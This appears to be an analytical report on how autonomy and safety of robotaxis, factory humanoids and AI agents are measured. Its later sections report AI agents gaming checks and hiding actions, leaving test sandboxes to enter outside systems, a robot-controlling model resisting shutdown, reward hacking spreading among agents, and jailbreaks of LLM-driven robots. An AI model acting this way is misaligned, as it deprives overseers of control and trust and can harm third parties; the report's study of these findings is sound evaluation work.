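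The staffing ratio rules out constant remote driving. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride. But short requests could be common. If each took 30 seconds and the staff were busy for half their shifts, they would answer about 1.8 requests per ride. Both assumptions are invented, and the real figure could be far lower. The staffing ratio therefore doesn't show whether a car needs help on nearly every trip or only rarely.

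An average also wouldn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for the answer. The answer normally comes quickly, but in a blackout the same car may ask again a few blocks later, while hundreds of others are asking too. Waiting for confirmation was cautious, but it left the fleet dependent on human helpers when they were busiest. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening.

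Remote staff can also introduce mistakes. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This case shows that the software's check on human advice can fail, but not how often it does.

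Markey's concern about delay is less convincing. A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and staff in the US, and 250 milliseconds between the car and staff in the Philippines. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's staff give advice while the car handles braking and steering. The delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can sometimes drive, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

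Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the use of these helpers. Responding to an earlier controversy over Waymo's staff in the Philippines, the newsletter Changing Lanes argued that remote assistance is neither new nor especially interesting. Waymo had indeed described the practice publicly in 2024, but a regulator can't tell how much the cars rely on it just from knowing that it exists.

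California publishes one kind of intervention rate for test cars. The state DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025 and includes "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Nuro's cars went 646 miles between disengagements in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, while Waymo and Zoox improved. Nuro's cars may have become worse, or the company may have tested them on harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. These figures don't show how often cars carrying paying passengers request remote help.

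### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known recent trial of robots in a working factory is Google DeepMind's test of Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that one model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

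The job was kitting, which means gathering parts in the order the line needs them. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put each in its assigned container, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). They did this correctly 96% of the time. According to the same report, DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving.

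Those omissions make the 96% score hard to interpret. It could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, in which case the true rate could be as low as 80%, or 960 in 1,000, which would put the true rate between about 95% and 97%. Neither report specifies whether an attempt was a single bracket or a whole kit. If it was a single bracket, a kit of ten would be entirely correct only 66% of the time. If it was a kit of ten, the robot placed about 99.6% of individual brackets correctly.

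Suppose a robot makes 60 independent attempts an hour. At 96% success, it fails

60 × 0.04 = 2.4

times an hour, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. It would get through a full hour without a failure only 9% of the time. To average one failure per shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%.

Whether 2.4 failures an hour is acceptable depends on whether the robot detects them and how long they take to fix. If the robot detects each failure and a worker needs two minutes to fix it, the robot takes up about five minutes of that worker's time per hour, so one person could look after several robots. If the robot doesn't detect a failure, a wrong bracket may reach the assembly line, where it could cause a far longer delay. In practice, failures also tend to cluster, since a tangled bin can make several attempts in a row fail.

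The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do this job on a real line, at least for a while, but much weaker evidence of general ability. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Apollo, running the previous model, picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts, from a table in 68% and from the floor in 46%. Some of the difference from 96% must come from the newer model, but the factory job was also narrower, with one kind of part and a fixed place to put it.

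The newer model's results on other tasks are uneven too. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time needs someone nearby.

### Other factories, warehouses and homes

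Companies with longer deployments usually publish total hours worked or items moved. Figure, a US maker of humanoids, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Agility Robotics reported the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These totals show that humanoids can do repetitive work for months. But they don't measure how often the robots needed help, since a robot that needed it with every tenth container could still reach the same total, only more slowly.

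Homes are harder because the tasks and surroundings keep changing. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it told buyers that an employee could operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. This help can be useful to owners and gives 1X recordings to train on, but a completed chore doesn't show that the robot can do it unaided.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, doubts that humanoids will soon be much more skillful. In a 2025 essay, he argued that they won't learn dexterity mainly from videos of people at work, because video doesn't record touch, on which human hands rely heavily. In the simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better with touch readings than with cameras alone, which supports part of his argument. The companies can best answer him with the Mercedes trial, which suggests that a robot can do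 some paid jobs without anything like human dexterity. The trial doesn't contradict Brooks, though, because picking up a rigid bracket requires much less sense of touch than buttoning a shirt.

### How demonstrations mislead

A video shows one attempt, and the company chooses which one. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, a crew that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. The video would be genuine, but viewers would greatly overestimate how reliable the robot is.

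In 2016, Tesla released a staged video of a car apparently driving itself to the company's offices. Tesla's director of Autopilot software later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had intervened during test runs. Viewers overestimated the car's adaptability, because following a prepared route is much easier than finding the way through unfamiliar streets.

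Hidden remote operation misleads people about who is making the decisions. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. An operator watching through a robot's cameras can understand a joke, recognize a half-hidden cup and recover from a fumble, and guests who don't know about the operator will credit the robot with these abilities. Such an event can fairly demonstrate the hardware, since the robots' arms and hands did make the movements.

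Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is true. A company can report only the task that went best, leave out attempts that staff stopped early, or count a job as autonomous when a person only gave advice. A fleet's intervention rate can also fall because the company moved the cars to easier streets.

### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

To compare two machines fairly, a buyer or regulator would need to know:

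- what counts as one attempt and as a success, including whether retries are allowed;
- the total number of attempts and hours, including those that staff cut short;
- how often people gave advice, took remote control or came to fix something, with each counted separately;
- how many minutes of human work this took per hour of operation;
- where the machine worked, and when its software or permitted area changed.

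Minutes of human work are an especially useful measure because they allow comparisons between very different machines. A car that needs ten three-second answers from a person has a higher intervention rate than a robot that needs one ten-minute rescue, but it takes up less human time. Waymo's staffing figures already give a rough upper limit on the minutes its remote staff work, but they leave out the people who go to stranded cars.

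Rules may eventually require some of these figures. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced plans for a bill that would require reporting on remote assistance. California's motor vehicle department has also made its largest changes to the state's driverless-car rules since 2018. The changes cover data collection and remote operation, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly.

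The companies' objections to disclosure have some merit. Nuro told Markey that details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities, and Waymo said that its request rates would help competitors track its engineering progress. Those are good reasons to withhold system designs and logs of individual incidents, but less persuasive reasons to withhold a yearly figure for human help per thousand miles, which would help an attacker very little. Collecting the data would also add little work, since Waymo, Tesla, Nuro and Motional all told Markey that they already log their remote sessions.

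## Safety evaluations and incident reports

Driverless cars and factory robots do jobs their owners chose, within limits their owners set. Safety evaluations test whether an AI system could do serious harm without human help and whether it would overstep its limits. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards for these tests, so those results don't describe the product customers use.

### A network with no planted way in

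The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security and no planted route in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

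The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows that a model can get through a fairly secure network on its own when nobody is watching, but not that it would get past a company's security staff.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second outside test, used real software and hardware and also found a large gain. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

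### Research at twice the old pace

AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to deal with other risks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure this speedup from inside the company. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

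METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The public evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models'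 scores rule this out.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied that share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Readers can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR wasn't paid, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

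The result concerns people and AI working together, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone. METR found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must nevertheless be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If computing still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so that part must triple. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and the computing used for experiments matter equally:

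progress in methods = √(labor × computing)

Tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

That agreement is weak support, because if labor accounted for two thirds of the progress instead of half, the same tripling would take only about five times the labor. Informal estimates of speedup also proved unreliable in METR's first trial with programmers.

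### How developers' thresholds use these findings

Leading developers publish thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protections. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

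Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. AISI believes its network results support the Critical rating OpenAI has given both Astra models. OpenAI added protections because of the rating but still released the models.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires that progress be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation by AI be a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document had a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

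In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

An estimate of 1.97 with this much uncertainty can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The response then depends on whether a company has to show that its model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't. OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the level, while Anthropic publicly treated an estimate just under the threshold as not having reached it. Anthropic also sets its own threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated research among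 recent policy changes.

### How often agents cheat

Tests of ability don't show whether an agent stays within its limits. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by fooling the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

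The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's article. Each is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
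| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, which allow models to attack some systems but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it analyzed attempted to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, according to 智东西. A configuration mistake had made one task impossible, and a model given that task kept trying forbidden approaches until it set off a security alert at AISI.

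An automated monitor found these attempts and may have missed others, so AISI treats its figures as minimums. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own counts. Asking the agent can't replace monitoring, because when AISI asked, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

Most of these tests run one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor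 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A low cheating rate among agents working alone can therefore understate the rate in a team. Suppose each agent has eight neighbors and each neighbor has a 2% chance of cheating unprompted. About 15% of agents would then have at least one cheating neighbor. If 44% of those agents and 2% of the rest went on to cheat, the overall rate after the first round would be about 8%, four times the rate for agents working alone. The new cheats could then influence others.

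### Forbidden means and different aims

The cheating in these tests counts as self-directed action, but in nearly every case the agent was still working on its assigned task. An agent that uses forbidden means to finish its task poses a different problem from one that pursues its own aims.

The most serious incidents disclosed in 2026 occurred during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had left the test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak security procedures at the company and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

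In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the internet. An agent in that position may mistake a real company's computer for part of the exercise. METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales that help in such cases: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how deceptive it was. Neither scale records what the agent was trying to achieve, so an agent cheating to pass a test and one with a hidden purpose could get the same grades.

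The two problems need different remedies. An agent that cheats to finish a task has no reason to keep cheating once the task is done, and developers can make cheating less likely with clearer limits, tighter sandboxes and training that doesn't reward shortcuts. An agent with an aim of its own could carry it from one task to the next, and might behave well whenever that served the aim. A test that offers an agent an easier way to finish its work would probably miss such an aim.

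Evidence of different aims is much thinner. The closest case is in Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), which found that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. That concern goes beyond its immediate task. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so this is not evidence of a hostile aim. Apollo worries that the same reasoning would preserve a bad goal just as well.

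Faisal reports that in August Anthropic published research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If cheating in ordinary training leads to worse misbehavior, it is worth preventing even when the cheating does no damage.

### Incidents without a count of runs

Developers rarely publish the count of comparable runs that would turn a list of incidents into a rate.

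Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

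Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million runs is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the 481 million runs gave the model no chance to enter anyone's system. The first rate is the better guide to what a model does when a test accidentally gives it internet access. Neither rate applies to customers' use, because the models ran without the safeguards that come with the released products.

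A trend in incidents is equally hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while agents do ten times as many tasks, the rate has fallen by 80%. Reports could also rise because companies search harder, even if the agents haven't changed. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) states that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. A list of incidents provides only some of those facts.

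A company that reports no incidents also needs to say how many runs it reviewed. If it found none in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day across a million daily runs.

### Robots that follow harmful instructions

A language model that controls a robot can injure someone if it misjudges a request. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several models whether a robot should carry out various requests. Every model approved at least one request that could cause serious harm, and most accepted a request to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. In *SafeAgentBench*, a 2024 test of simulated household robots, the most cautious system refused only about 10% of detailed requests for hazardous tasks.

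People can also deliberately manipulate robots controlled by language models. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey and colleagues (2024) got three robot systems, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful commands, in many cases on every attempt. Because people supplied the harmful goals, these failures are examples of misuse rather than of robots directing themselves.

One experiment came closer to self-directed action. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in February 2026 that a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol acted to stay on in 3 of 10 trials after seeing a person press a shutdown button. The model was trying to finish its patrol, so it too was pursuing an assigned task by forbidden means, and ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. Even so, an emergency stop should cut the power directly, without depending on software that the model can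 change.

All of these tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which may be better at recognizing a dangerous request. Even a robot that refuses dangerous requests would not be safe, because it can carry out a harmless one in a dangerous way. For example, researchers had to halt GPT-6 Astra's trials on real robots, though they had asked it only to do benchmark tasks. Limits on speed and force apply whatever commands the model sends, so they protect people from both clumsy movements and harmful instructions.

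### Does disobedience rise with ability?

On the whole, the cheating studies don't show that more capable models are less obedient. If they did, the argument that more capable models are more dangerous would be much stronger. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. In Gray Swan's test, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead most of the capability tests. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

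However, AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating more often than any other public model, was OpenAI's newest model when METR tested it. A model can evidently respect one kind of limit and break another.

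The low rates may also understate cheating by the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes more tests than its predecessor did, and NIST warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat. If two successive models both cheat 10% of the time, but evaluators catch 90% of the cheating by the first and 30% by the second, the measured rate will fall from 9% to 3%. AISI's comparison also covers only five models, too few to rule out a moderate trend.

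Together, the results are good evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically make models disobedient, and that developers can reduce disobedience in the situations they test. They are weaker evidence about situations nobody has tested. A constant or falling rate of disobedience also doesn't guarantee less harm because, as AISI points out, a more capable model can do more damage when a forbidden approach succeeds. For example, an agent that attacks the wrong computer does much more harm if it can break in.

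### Low risk for lack of ability

METR applied this reasoning to Anthropic's models in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

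Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if it had. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's private version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

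A simple formula shows why the reason for a low risk matters as much as the estimate:

chance of catastrophe = m × k × s

Here m is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, k is the chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and s is the chance that safeguards would fail. With made-up values of 5%, 1% and 50%, the risk of catastrophe is their product, 1 in 4,000. If k rises to 50% while the chances of misalignment and safeguard failure stay the same, the risk becomes 1 in 80, which is 50 times as high.

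To keep the risk unchanged, developers would have to make misalignment or safeguard failures 50 times less likely. The formula may be too optimistic, because a more capable model could be harder to monitor, which would raise s. Anthropic's report lists two related weaknesses in its case: capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

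METR's judgment applies to the models of July 2026, and limited ability offers less protection with each stronger release. In AISI's network tests, that protection wore off in only eight months. Misalignment and monitoring are harder to measure than hacking ability. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal Risk Report to work from, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither.
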